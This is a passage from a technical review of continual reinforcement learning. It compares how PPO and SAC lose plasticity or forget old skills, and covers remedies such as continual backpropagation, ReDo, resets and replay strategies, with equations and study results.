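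4. When the total exceeds 1, it replaces the eligible unit with the lowest $u$ and subtracts 1 from the total. In this example, that happens about once every 39 updates.

The new unit gets random incoming weights, like those at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero. It therefore doesn't affect the network's output until gradient descent changes its outgoing weights. Its usefulness also starts at zero, so without the age limit the algorithm would immediately replace it.

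This combination prevented the decline in Ant and in two other simulated robots, whereas L2 regularization alone allowed some decline in one of them. But continual backpropagation does not protect old skills, as Dohare and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures a unit's usefulness only on current data. If a unit is important on ice but inactive on dry ground, the algorithm may replace it during a long spell on dry ground, and the agent would lose part of its skill on ice.

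### Which remedies work for PPO

Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO under three kinds of change. Their main environment was a small maze in which the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. Training ran for ten rounds, with 100 mazes at a time. Between rounds, they either shuffled the parts of the image, replaced the mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old ones.

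One study compared an agent that kept its weights with one that started each round from random weights. The agent that kept its weights fell behind when the researchers shuffled the image or replaced the mazes. When they added mazes, it benefited somewhat from its earlier training but did worse on mazes it had never practised.

The result with replaced mazes is the clearest evidence of lost plasticity. The new mazes came from the same random generator as the old ones, so a bad match between particular tasks can't explain the deficit. Juliani and Ash saw no collapse in longer training runs without changes, but Dohare and colleagues did see one with Ant. Whether PPO fails in a fixed environment evidently depends on the task and the training settings.

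The table summarizes how their remedies did in the mazes:

| Remedy | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L2 regularization | Pulls weights toward zero | Helped |
| Regenerative regularization | Pulls weights toward their initial values | Helped |
| Soft shrink and perturb | After every update, shrinks all weights slightly and adds a little fresh randomness | Helped, with the best results on unseen mazes |
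| ReDo | Gives inactive units new weights | Helped less, and did worse than no remedy when mazes were added |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the signals within each layer | Helped on training mazes, but not reliably on unseen ones |
| CReLU | Passes on both the positive and the negative part of each signal | Failed when the image was shuffled |
| Resetting the output layers | Replaces only the final weights | Failed |
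| Plasticity injection | Freezes the old output layers and adds new trainable ones | Did worse than no remedy |

Soft shrink and perturb combined with layer normalization gave the best results overall. The same methods did well in CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, regenerative regularization and soft shrink and perturb each raised the score. Most of these comparisons used only five runs per method, and Juliani and Ash chose the settings by testing them on shuffled images, so small differences in ranking mean little.

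The successful methods tend to keep the weights near their initial range. Agents whose weights had grown more also tended to lose more performance. The number of inactive units was another predictor, but for performance on the training mazes it added nothing once the analysis accounted for weight size. These are correlations, so they don't establish that large weights cause the loss. Klein and colleagues find a similar pattern across the wider literature, where general regularization methods often do better than methods designed to preserve plasticity.

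### When the policy becomes too certain

For robots controlled by PPO, part of the problem may be how much the policy varies its actions. In continuous control, the network usually outputs an average action $\mu$, and the agent samples its action from a normal distribution around $\mu$. The standard deviation $\sigma$ determines how much the agent explores. PPO adjusts $\sigma$ during training, often shrinking it as the agent becomes more certain.

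Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, linked a shrinking $\sigma$ to loss of plasticity. For a single action dimension, the log-probability of an action $a$ is

$$\log\pi(a|s) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log\sigma + \text{constant}.$$

Its slope with respect to $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Sampled actions typically lie about one $\sigma$ from $\mu$, so the slope has a typical size of about $1/\sigma$. The curvature, or the rate at which the slope changes, has size $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the typical slope becomes ten times as steep and the curvature a hundred times as large.

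Grieco and colleagues proved that PPO's full clipped objective behaves similarly under certain assumptions. For the gradient $g$ of a batch, they derived the lower bound

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g\| \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_s\|J(s)\|^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is the standard deviation of the policy that collected the batch, and $J(s)$ measures how strongly the network's weights affect the average action. PPO changes its policy only a little in each round, so $\sigma$ stays close to $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ and the bound grows as $1/\sigma$. A second theorem gives a lower bound on the largest curvature in any direction, and this bound grows as $1/\sigma^2$.

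The bounds guarantee this growth only if $J$ and the factors in $c$ don't shrink along with $\sigma$. The value of $c$ depends on whether a few extreme batches dominate the average gradient, and on how large the gradient of PPO's objective is compared with that of the log-probability. This relative size could well shrink, because as the agent's actions become more alike, their advantages may become smaller too, although many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch. Grieco and colleagues measured both quantities during training on a robot-arm task and found that they stayed stable, but had no efficient way to check the corresponding assumptions for the curvature.

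High curvature makes learning unstable. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $h$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta h$. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $h = 100$, one step lands exactly at the bottom. If $\sigma$ then halves, $h$ rises to 400 and the factor becomes −3, so each step overshoots the bottom and triples the distance from it. Adam corrects for larger gradients, but it doesn't remove the instability caused by higher curvature.

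After the environment changes, a very certain policy therefore rarely tries the new actions it needs, and its updates are more likely to overshoot.

To check the theory, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach targets and reset $\sigma$ to its initial value every 500 rounds of training. The gradient grew slightly faster than $1/\sigma$, and the curvature grew roughly as $1/\sigma^2$. Each reset changed $\sigma$ abruptly while the network's weights changed slowly, so $\sigma$ probably caused these effects.

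They also repeated the changing-friction experiment with Ant, again with 100 runs per method. Standard PPO's $\sigma$ collapsed along with its reward, while L2 regularization and continual backpropagation kept $\sigma$ higher. Two more experiments separated the effects of instability and lack of exploration. In one, PPO followed its usual shrinking $\sigma$ schedule but took smaller steps as $\sigma$ fell. It no longer collapsed, but its reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. In the other, standard PPO followed the $\sigma$ schedule recorded from an agent with tuned Adam and L2 regularization, and it did as well as that agent.

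The comparison also changed the ranking of the remedies. Dohare and colleagues had scored agents with random variation in their actions, which penalizes a noisy policy even if its average action is good. Grieco and colleagues switched this variation off at the end of training, and continual backpropagation then scored 20% lower than both L2 regularization and standard PPO with the borrowed schedule.

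Grieco and colleagues conclude that $\sigma$ can fully explain why these remedies work. That is a reasonable reading of the Ant results, but $\sigma$ can't be the whole explanation for PPO. Juliani and Ash's maze agents also lost plasticity, and they had no $\sigma$ because they chose among four discrete moves. A policy over discrete moves can also become too certain, but Juliani and Ash did not test whether this caused the loss.

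Grieco and colleagues used the robot arm to test adaptation to a single change. After 5,000 rounds of training, they locked the joint at the arm's base and trained the agents for up to 500 more rounds. In some agents, they reset $\sigma$ to 1 when they locked the joint. These agents adapted much faster than those that kept their small $\sigma$, and had solved the altered task after 100 rounds. The reset did not change the network's weights, so those weights could still learn. Rewarding randomness more strongly, without a reset, also helped.

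They then tried the policies from round 100 on a real arm with 50 target positions. The policy with the reset had an average score of 0.045, while the three without it scored between −0.013 and −0.009. They tested only one trained network per method, the one with the median result in simulation, so the statistical tests show that these policies differed but not how much results would vary between training runs.

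### How SAC can learn too much from its early data

SAC's entropy target makes it less likely to become too certain, but its replay buffer creates another risk. If the buffer keeps everything, the agent trains on its earliest transitions far more often than on later ones. With one batch of 256 per step, the expected number of times that SAC has used a transition from step $t$ by step $T$ is about

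$$256\,\ln(T/t).$$

After a million steps, SAC has used a transition from step 1,000 about 1,770 times, but one from step 500,000 only about 180 times.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed that an agent's tendency to overfit early experience, which they call the primacy bias, can harm later learning. They let SAC collect 100 transitions from a simulated four-legged robot, updated its networks 100,000 times on those data alone, and then continued with normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

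In a less extreme experiment, SAC made nine updates per step instead of one and again performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave the failed agent's replay buffer to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but could no longer learn from them. This is much stronger evidence of lost plasticity than a low score alone, which could also result from poor exploration.

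Another study looked for the cause inside the networks. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each unit a score by dividing its average activity by the average for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a unit is dormant if it is at most a tenth as active as the average unit.

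The share of dormant units rose during training in DQN agents playing Atari games and in SAC agents controlling simulated robots. It rose faster when the agents made more updates per step. Most dormant units never became active again, and removing them did not affect performance.

Changing targets seem to be the main cause of dormant units, and a critic that learns by bootstrapping has targets that change constantly. The number of dormant units also grew when an agent trained on a fixed set of recorded data, so new observations weren't necessary for the growth. The number fell when the targets were fixed as well. In an image classifier, it rose sharply each time Sokar and colleagues shuffled the labels.

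Sokar and colleagues also trained a fresh network and a used DQN network with many dormant units to imitate a successful agent. The fresh network improved steadily, while the used one got worse and gained more dormant units.

Their remedy, ReDo, checks the network at regular intervals, gives every dormant unit new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Unlike continual backpropagation, it can replace many units at once, or none. With ReDo, DQN no longer collapsed when it made more updates per step, and it could benefit from the extra training.

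### Why a reset is cheap for SAC and expensive for PPO

As a simpler remedy, Nikishin and colleagues replaced all of SAC's networks with randomly initialized ones every 200,000 steps but kept the replay buffer. Across a set of simulated control tasks, this raised the average of the middle half of the scores from 501 to 656 out of 1,000. With 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled performance. On a running task that SAC already learned well, resets didn't help, but the agent recovered its earlier performance within a few thousand steps.

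SAC recovers quickly because its buffer still contains its past experience. At 32 updates per step, it can make 160,000 updates while collecting only 5,000 new transitions. PPO uses each batch briefly, then discards it. With Juliani and Ash's settings, which use each transition three times in batches of 64, PPO would need about 3.4 million new steps to make the same number of updates. SAC also performed much worse when Nikishin and colleagues periodically emptied its buffer.

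A reset also erases PPO's old skills and any knowledge that might help with the next task. Dohare and colleagues therefore consider full resets practical only for agents with a large buffer. Continual backpropagation and ReDo are better suited to PPO because they replace only part of the network. Reset and Distill saves each skill in a second network before resetting the learner.

Resets are less useful for SAC once the environment has changed. Nikishin and colleagues used tasks that stayed the same, so all the stored transitions remained accurate. After a change, the reset network would mainly learn the old task from a buffer full of old data. That is useful if the old task may return and the agent can tell the two tasks apart. Otherwise the agent must discard the outdated transitions, which are the data that would have let it relearn quickly after a reset.

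### Results in a game without separate tasks

Most of these experiments changed the environment at set times or not at all. Mohamed and colleagues tested three remedies with PPO in AgarCL, where conditions change gradually as the agent's cell grows. They used the easier version of the game, with more food, and ran each method ten times.

Plain PPO began to decline before 100 million frames, while the agents with a remedy did not. At the end of training, plain PPO had an average score of 763. Shrink and Perturb, which here shrank the weights and added fresh random ones every 500,000 steps, reached 2,074. Continual backpropagation reached 3,676 and ReDo 4,234. For every method, the standard deviation across runs was close to the average or larger, so the difference between continual backpropagation and ReDo could easily be due to chance.

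ReDo did less well in two other studies. In a preliminary test on Ant by Dohare and colleagues, ReDo with L2 regularization did worse than L2 regularization alone, and in the mazes ReDo was one of the less effective remedies. But the three studies used different tasks, different thresholds for dormancy and different intervals between checks. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025), who present *Plasticine*, a software package for comparing such methods, note that the field has no standard benchmarks or evaluation rules, which makes fair comparisons difficult.

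Mohamed and colleagues did not directly test whether PPO's decline came from lost plasticity, for example by training a fresh network on the same data. Even with the remedies, no agent played well, and in the standard game with less food the agents showed little sign of learning. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the main obstacles are exploration and the long delay between an action and its consequences.

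## PPO and SAC compared through the same changes

Most of the studies above tested either PPO or SAC, so differences between their results may come from the tasks, networks or scoring rather than the algorithms. A few studies have put both algorithms through the same changes, and two of them seem to contradict each other. In one, PPO lost its first skill long before SAC did, while in the other, SAC's forgetting score was almost three times PPO's.

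### Parking at four angles

Nolle and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 steps on each of their four parking tasks, in the order perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. They compared PPO and SAC with Drama, a model-based algorithm that learns to simulate the environment and trains a PPO agent inside the simulation. They ran PPO and SAC five times each and Drama three times.

In the first 500,000 steps, the agents learned perpendicular parking and became slightly better at 25° diagonal parking, which they hadn't yet practised. When the second task began, PPO and Drama quickly lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking. SAC began to lose it only at about step 1.25 million, halfway through the third task.

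PPO's backward transfer over the whole sequence was −0.904. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so PPO must have averaged a success rate of at least 90% on the first three tasks immediately after training on each, and then lost nearly all of it.

Drama's result is a little surprising because the car handles the same way in all four tasks, so a model of its movements should stay accurate from one task to the next. Nolle and colleagues suggest that Drama's policy was still specific to each task and forgot for the same reasons as an ordinary PPO policy. An accurate model might help an agent relearn how to park, but it doesn't prevent forgetting.

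Nolle and colleagues also ran the sequence in reverse, starting with parallel parking. Again, PPO and Drama forgot after the switches, while SAC kept its skills for as long as its buffer contained enough old data. But all three algorithms did worse on the diagonal and perpendicular tasks than in the original order. The researchers suspect that parallel parking gave the agents habits that made the later tasks harder.

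The reward for parallel parking was badly designed, though. Nolle and colleagues had developed it for perpendicular parking, and it compared the car's direction with that of the space, so a car that parked well but faced the other way received a lower reward. Even after a million steps on this task alone, PPO succeeded only about 60% of the time. The poor results in the reversed order may come from starting with parallel parking, which the agents never properly learned.

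Finally, Nolle and colleagues chose a task at random for each episode. The agents trained for 2 million steps, or about 500,000 per task, as before. All three algorithms reached about the same success rates as agents trained on a single task. One network could therefore perform all four tasks, so the performance losses when the tasks were learned in sequence came from interference, not from a conflict between the tasks.

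### What remained in SAC's buffer

SAC's buffer of 1 million transitions had room for exactly two tasks. It therefore lost nothing before step 1 million, although the first task's share shrank as new data came in. After that, the oldest data went first. If $t$ is the number of steps in millions, the first task's share was

$$p(t) = \begin{cases} 0.5/t & \text{for } 0.5 \le t \le 1 \\ 1.5 - t & \text{for } 1 \le t \le 1.5 \\ 0 & \text{for } t \ge 1.5 \end{cases}$$

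The same calculation gives the shares of the other tasks:

| Step | Perpendicular | 25° diagonal | 50° diagonal | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 750,000 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 million | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.25 million | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 million | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.75 million | 0% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 million | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

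SAC thus kept training on data from the first task, perpendicular parking, for up to a million steps after its last attempt at it. PPO stopped training on that data as soon as it had used its last batch.

SAC's decline began when the first task still made up about a quarter of the buffer. That share can be enough, because SAC learned the tasks together in mixed training, where each supplied about a quarter of the data. But in mixed training the agent kept attempting every task, so it could discover when its critic overrated a bad manoeuvre. When the tasks came in sequence, SAC could only replay old attempts at earlier tasks, which might not include that manoeuvre. The third task may also have contributed, because it began at step 1 million, just when SAC started to discard data from the first.

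Changing only the size of the buffer would test the explanation directly. If the buffer held 250,000 transitions, it would have no data from perpendicular parking left by step 750,000, and SAC should forget the task much sooner. Nolle and colleagues did not run this experiment. PPO and SAC also differ in how they explore and how often they update their networks, so the main evidence for the buffer's role is when SAC forgets the task, which fits the explanation well.

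SAC's apparent advantage also depends on when it is tested. An experiment that ended at step 1 million would have shown almost no forgetting, but by the end of the sequence, the buffer contained nothing from the first two tasks. Nolle and colleagues therefore conclude that replay delayed and slowed forgetting but did not prevent it.

### Why SAC's forgetting score can be higher

In *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues (2025) compared PPO and SAC on five robot-arm tasks from Continual World: closing a faucet, pressing a handle, pushing an object, closing a window and unplugging a peg. They trained the agents on each task for 1 million steps and averaged the results over 20 runs.

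Besides sequential fine-tuning, they tested three ways of protecting old skills. The L2 method penalizes moving the weights away from the values they had after the previous tasks, unlike the L2 regularization described earlier, which pulls weights toward zero. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) applies a similar penalty that is stronger for weights that matter more to the old tasks. PackNet freezes the part of the network that each task uses.

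| Method | Algorithm | Success right after training | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | PPO | 0.435 | 0.164 | 0.271 | −0.007 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | SAC | 0.976 | 0.212 | 0.764 | 0.458 |
| L2 | PPO | 0.332 | 0.348 | −0.016 | −0.138 |
| L2 | SAC | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.072 | −0.886 |
| EWC | PPO | 0.390 | 0.375 | 0.015 | −0.050 |
| EWC | SAC | 0.868 | 0.817 | 0.051 | −0.127 |
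| PackNet | PPO | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.073 | −0.053 |
| PackNet | SAC | 0.831 | 0.842 | −0.011 | −0.735 |

Dziarmaga and colleagues report the last three columns. The column for success right after training is final success plus forgetting, which follows from Continual World's definitions of these scores.

With sequential fine-tuning, SAC learned the tasks almost perfectly, while PPO succeeded less than half the time even right after training, so SAC's success rate had further to fall. SAC's final success rate of 0.212 is about what an agent would score if it solved the last task and failed the other four.

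The average loss on the four earlier tasks was 0.955 for SAC and 0.339 for PPO. This excludes the last task, where forgetting is always zero. SAC therefore lost at least 95% of its skill on the earlier tasks. PPO lost between 62% and 100% of its skill on them, depending on how much of its final success came from the last task, so either algorithm could have lost the larger proportion.

In the parking study, where PPO learned its tasks well, its average loss on the earlier tasks was 0.904, close to SAC's loss on the robot-arm tasks. So PPO's low forgetting score in the Continual World comparison is not good evidence that on-policy learning protects old skills.

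Giving both algorithms the same number of steps contributed to the difference, because PPO usually needs many more steps than SAC to learn a control task. One could instead train each algorithm on each task until it reaches, say, 90% success. Both would then have learned each task equally well before starting the next, but PPO would spend more steps on every task, including the later ones that cause it to forget what it learned earlier.

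How SAC handles old data also matters. Continual World normally empties the replay buffer at each task switch, but Dziarmaga and colleagues say only that their setup is similar to that benchmark, not whether they emptied the buffer. This probably makes little difference to the final forgetting score, because Continual World's usual buffer holds 1 million transitions, exactly as many as the agent collects in one task. Even without clearing, it would contain only data from the last task by the end of the sequence. The buffer in the parking study, by contrast, could hold all the data from two tasks.

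The forward transfer score indirectly suggests that they cleared the buffer. In the earlier experiments with pairs of tasks, carrying the old buffer into a new task lowered SAC's average transfer from 0.35 to −0.59. SAC's transfer of 0.458 under sequential fine-tuning would be surprisingly high if data from the previous task had made up at least half of its buffer for the first 500,000 steps of each new task.

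The two studies are therefore compatible. SAC kept its parking skill while it was still training on old data. In the robot-arm experiment, it had no old data left by the final test and lost nearly everything it had learned. PPO had no old data in either study, and its forgetting score was high where it had learned the tasks well and low where it had not.

The protection methods reduced forgetting for both algorithms, but PPO's final success rate stayed below 0.4, mostly because it failed to learn the tasks well in the first place. Its success rate right after training never exceeded 0.46. PPO also forgot slightly with PackNet, which removes less important weights and then retrains the rest. SAC can do this retraining with data from its buffer. Dziarmaga and colleagues suggest that PPO forgot because its objective does not suit many gradient steps on the same data.

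PPO had better transfer scores than SAC with all three protection methods, but the scoring method probably exaggerates the difference. The same drop in performance lowers the score less when agents trained from scratch do badly, as PPO's probably did.

### What replay needs in order to protect a skill

An argument that off-policy learning resists forgetting might run as follows. SAC stores what happened in the old environment and keeps training on it, so its networks continue to fit the old task while they learn the new one. For this to work, four conditions have to hold:

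1. The buffer still contains enough data from the old environment.
2. Those data are still true.
3. The agent can tell which environment it is in.
4. One network can represent good behaviour in both environments.

The first condition depends on buffer size and task length. A method that chooses what to store can keep a sample of old data for longer, but SAC does not do this by default.

Whether old data are still accurate depends on what else the agent observes. A record of a car approaching a diagonal space remains accurate when the agent moves on to parallel parking, because the car still handles the same way and the record refers to a particular space. A record of a robot pushing off with a leg that has since broken is accurate only for the unbroken robot, and it helps preserve the old gait only if the agent can tell that the record belongs to a different situation.

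The parking agents could evidently tell their tasks apart, because mixed training would otherwise have produced a compromise between them. Mixed training also confirmed that one network was large enough for all four tasks. The parking study met all the conditions until SAC's buffer ran out of old data, so it is a favourable case for replay.

SAC can perform badly even with data from every task. When Wołczyk and colleagues let it keep every transition from Continual World's full sequence, its final success rate was only 0.12. The agent had task labels and enough storage, but it learned new tasks badly while training on so much old data. Separate networks could have represented all the skills, and a single network might have too, but SAC's training did not find suitable weights.

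### When the stored data are no longer true

A problem with a single step shows how old data can slow adaptation. Suppose an action used to earn a reward of 1 and now earns 0. The agent sees no sign of the change except the reward. If a share $p$ of its records for this action come from before the change, a critic that estimates a value $v$ has the average squared error

$$p\,(1-v)^2 + (1-p)\,(0-v)^2.$$

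This is smallest when $v = p$. With 80% old data, the critic therefore values a worthless action at 0.8.

Suppose another action always earns 0.4, and the agent takes whichever action has the higher estimated value. Its buffer holds 1 million records of the first action, all from before the change. Each new attempt replaces one of them, so the agent keeps choosing the worthless action for 600,000 steps, until $p$ falls to 0.4. SAC would choose it somewhat less persistently because it also explores at random, but its critics would have the same bias. PPO's first full batch after the change would contain only rewards of 0. PPO would still need several updates to change its policy, but the old rewards would no longer push its critic's estimates toward 1.

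If the old reward returned while $p$ was still 0.5, the agent with the buffer would already be taking the right action, but it would have kept its old skill only because it had not yet adapted. Its estimate would still be wrong, at 0.5 instead of 1. If the agent received a signal that identified the environment, its critic could learn a value of 1 for the old environment and 0 for the new one, and the old data would do no harm.

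Old data can still be worth keeping when the change is small. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the choice between using a whole buffer of $N$ records and using only the newest $w$. Suppose the agent estimates a quantity that has shifted by $M$, and each record contains random noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If a share $\rho$ of the whole buffer is outdated, and a share $\rho_w$ of the newest records, the expected squared errors are

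$$E_{\text{all}} = \rho^2M^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad E_{\text{recent}} = \rho_w^2M^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{w}.$$

The first part of each sum comes from outdated records and the second from noise, which matters less as more records are averaged. For example, suppose a buffer holds 10,000 records, half of them outdated, and a window holds the newest 100, all from the new environment. If $\sigma$ and the shift are both 1, the error is about 0.25 with the whole buffer and 0.01 with the window. If the shift is only 0.1, the whole buffer gives the better estimate, with an error of 0.0026. The two are equally good at a shift of about 0.2.

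Yang and colleagues then used a simulated walking robot to compare two versions of DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment from replayed data. One version used the full buffer, and the other used only the newest 10,000 transitions (about twenty episodes). They changed the robot after 40,000 frames and averaged the returns over the next 90,000. Each result is the mean of five runs.

| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 transitions |
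|---|---|---|
| All motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
| One motor permanently dead | 232 | 404 |
| Strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data worked better when the loss of strength was permanent, but keeping it worked better when the same loss came and went every 20,000 frames. In the alternating case, agents with the full buffer recovered more strongly each time the motors returned to full strength. The full buffer was also better for small permanent changes, such as a 30% loss of motor strength, but it was worse when the motors lost half their strength. The crossover was somewhere between 40% and 50%.

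These results isolate the effect of old data better than a comparison of PPO with SAC does, because both agents used the same algorithm. But they only approximate on-policy learning, since even the newest 10,000 transitions come from several versions of the policy. The result when the environment didn't change also shows a disadvantage that PPO always has, because an agent that discards valid data has less to learn from.

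*Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes the same danger in off-policy learning and proposes setting each stored transition's priority according to how much the change has affected its value. On four simulated robot tasks, this improved performance by 11.54% over other replay methods.

### How both algorithms adapt to a broken robot

When part of a robot breaks, some of its old data becomes false. In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) trained PPO and SAC to make the four-legged robot Ant run, then damaged its right rear leg. They tested four separate faults: a hip that could barely move, an almost locked ankle, a lower leg with half cut off, and a broken lower leg still attached by a loose joint. After each fault, they either kept or reset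 the networks and either kept or emptied the stored data, and ran each combination 30 times.

The table gives average returns for agents that kept their networks. The scores after 300,000 steps come from whichever treatment of the stored data worked better.

| Fault | PPO at once | SAC at once | PPO after 300,000 steps | SAC after 300,000 steps | Better choice for SAC's buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
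| Stiff hip | 3,075 | 2,831 | 4,464 | 4,343 | Keep |
| Broken leg, still attached | 6,167 | 5,643 | 5,463 | 5,842 | Keep |
| Locked ankle | 1,200 | Below 400 | 2,139 | 2,569 | Empty |
| Half of lower leg missing | 811 | Below 400 | 2,374 | 2,312 | Empty |

The results fit the condition that keeping SAC's buffer helps only if the old data are still accurate. With a stiff hip or a broken but attached leg, the old policy still worked fairly well, so much of the stored data was probably still accurate. With a locked ankle or half the lower leg missing, the old policy largely failed, and SAC did better with an empty buffer. If SAC kept its buffer of 1 million transitions from the undamaged robot, then after 300,000 steps 70% of the data still came from before the damage.

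The differences between keeping and emptying the buffer were not consistently significant, so the evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests. PPO's small store of data made little difference, because PPO discards it after one update.

PPO coped better than SAC with the more severe faults before adapting to them. Schoepp and colleagues attribute this to SAC's more random policy, which still varied its actions considerably and kept sending commands to the disabled joint, whereas PPO's policy had become almost deterministic. After 300,000 steps, the two algorithms performed about equally well. However, PPO had trained on the undamaged robot for 20 million steps, and SAC for only 3 million.

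Over longer training, SAC adapted with far less new experience. With the locked ankle, it took about 2 million steps to reach a level of performance that PPO reached after about 17.5 million. PPO generally ended with higher returns, but it trained for ten times as long after the fault.

After 300,000 steps, PPO agents that kept their old networks got two to nine times as much reward as agents that started from scratch. In the robot-arm sequence, by contrast, PPO's transfer was −0.007. The damaged Ant still had to run forward, so much of its old gait remained useful, while the arm had to do something new with different objects. Before the fault, PPO had also learned to run well, so it had much more to transfer.

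The results were different in a second environment, where a robot arm had to reach a target while a faulty position sensor always gave the same reading. After 30,000 steps, PPO agents that had kept their networks had an average return of −47.5, about as bad as at the start, whereas those with new networks had −23.6. SAC scored about −23 or slightly lower whether it kept its networks or not. PPO's nearly deterministic policy may have explored too little to change its old behaviour, much as a shrinking $\sigma$ can slow adaptation, but Schoepp and colleagues did not test this.

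The experiments did not include repairing the robots and testing them again. The results therefore show how PPO and SAC use old knowledge after a change, but not which algorithm would have forgotten how to control an undamaged robot.

### Changes without separate tasks

Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, SAC and DQN in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, using six environments that changed without warning. In some, a physical property drifted, such as the power of a car that had to climb a hill. In others, the rewards switched, so that a spacecraft had to land on a different pad. They ran each method ten times and measured the return the agents earned while learning.

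PPO had the highest average return of all the methods in three of the six environments, and in a fourth it matched the best version of SAC. Störck and colleagues attribute this to PPO not learning from outdated transitions. But PPO failed to learn a task in which the agent had to choose between two boxes, and its return dropped sharply while it was balancing a pendulum on a cart whose mass was decreasing. Avoiding old data evidently doesn't ensure that an agent adapts. DQN's poor adaptation may have little to do with replay and more to do with its random exploration, which follows a schedule designed for environments that do not change.

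Störck and colleagues also modified SAC and DQN so that the critic's estimates for randomly chosen states drifted back toward a neutral value. This improved both algorithms in every environment they tested. The method weakens estimates that the agent has not confirmed recently, so it deliberately gives up some memory to adapt faster. That is sensible if old conditions never return, but the scores do not include a test in which they do.

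In AgarCL, the rules stay the same but the agent's situation changes as its cell grows. Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC on the full game for 160 million frames, with ten runs each. They also created smaller games without opponents, in which the agent only has to collect food. In the versions shown here, the game never restarts:

| Game | DQN | PPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
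| Full game | 4 | 8 | 22 | 0.06 |
| Food along a square path, no loss of mass | 619 | 335 | 419 | 0.01 |
| Scattered food, no loss of mass | 21,402 | 21,970 | 21,997 | 112 |
| Scattered food, cell starts small and loses mass | 132 | 4,018 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Scattered food, cell starts large and loses mass | −828 | 5,064 | −968 | −973 |

SAC's lead in the full game means little. All three algorithms failed to learn a useful policy, and the standard deviations were 3.1 for DQN, 8.3 for PPO and 11.1 for SAC. Mohamed and colleagues also reused the settings that worked best with scattered food and no loss of mass for the full game. PPO is especially sensitive to its settings, and often collapsed in one small game with settings from another.

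PPO's advantage is much larger in the last two games. Compared with a human player's score of 7,215 in both, PPO had learned a reasonable policy, while SAC did no better than random actions in one game and barely better in the other. Outdated data probably don't explain this gap, because these games have no opponents and their rules do not change. For example, a record of a small cell moving quickly is still accurate for small cells after the agent has grown.

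PPO's advantage doesn't seem to depend on continual learning either. Mohamed and colleagues also tested versions that restarted after a fixed number of steps. In those where the cell lost mass, PPO again did best with scattered food. With a small starting cell, it scored 650, against 214 for DQN and 16 for SAC. Recordings from related games showed DQN and SAC getting stuck in corners, which suggests that they explored badly. Their low scores may therefore reflect a failure to learn to collect food rather than forgetting.

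## Keeping old behaviour by rehearsing it

An agent can keep an old skill by training on stored data from the old task while it learns a new one. SAC does this only while its ordinary replay buffer still holds transitions from the old task. Rehearsal methods, also called replay methods, specify which data to keep and how to train on it.

### Which transitions to keep

A first-in-first-out buffer keeps the newest data, which is a poor choice if old tasks may return. Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of everything the agent has experienced, and it works without knowing how long training will last. Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule. A buffer with room for $n$ items stores the $t$-th item with probability

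$$\min(n/t,\ 1).$$

Once the buffer is full, each item it accepts replaces a randomly chosen old one.

Under this rule every past item is equally likely to be in the buffer. Suppose that before item $t$ arrives, each earlier item is there with probability $n/(t-1)$. The new item enters with probability $n/t$ and then replaces any particular item with probability $1/n$, so a stored item survives with probability $1-1/t = (t-1)/t$. Its overall chance of being in the buffer is now

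$$\frac{n}{t-1}\cdot\frac{t-1}{t} = \frac{n}{t},$$

the same as for the new item. A simple way to get the same result is to give every item a random number on arrival and keep the $n$ items with the highest numbers.

In the parking study, SAC's buffer of 1 million transitions ended up with nothing from the first two tasks. With reservoir sampling, it would have held about 250,000 transitions from each of the four tasks. But new data enter a reservoir slowly. After 19 tasks of 500,000 steps each, an agent 100,000 steps into the twentieth would have only 1% of its buffer filled with data from the current task, compared with 10% in a first-in-first-out buffer.

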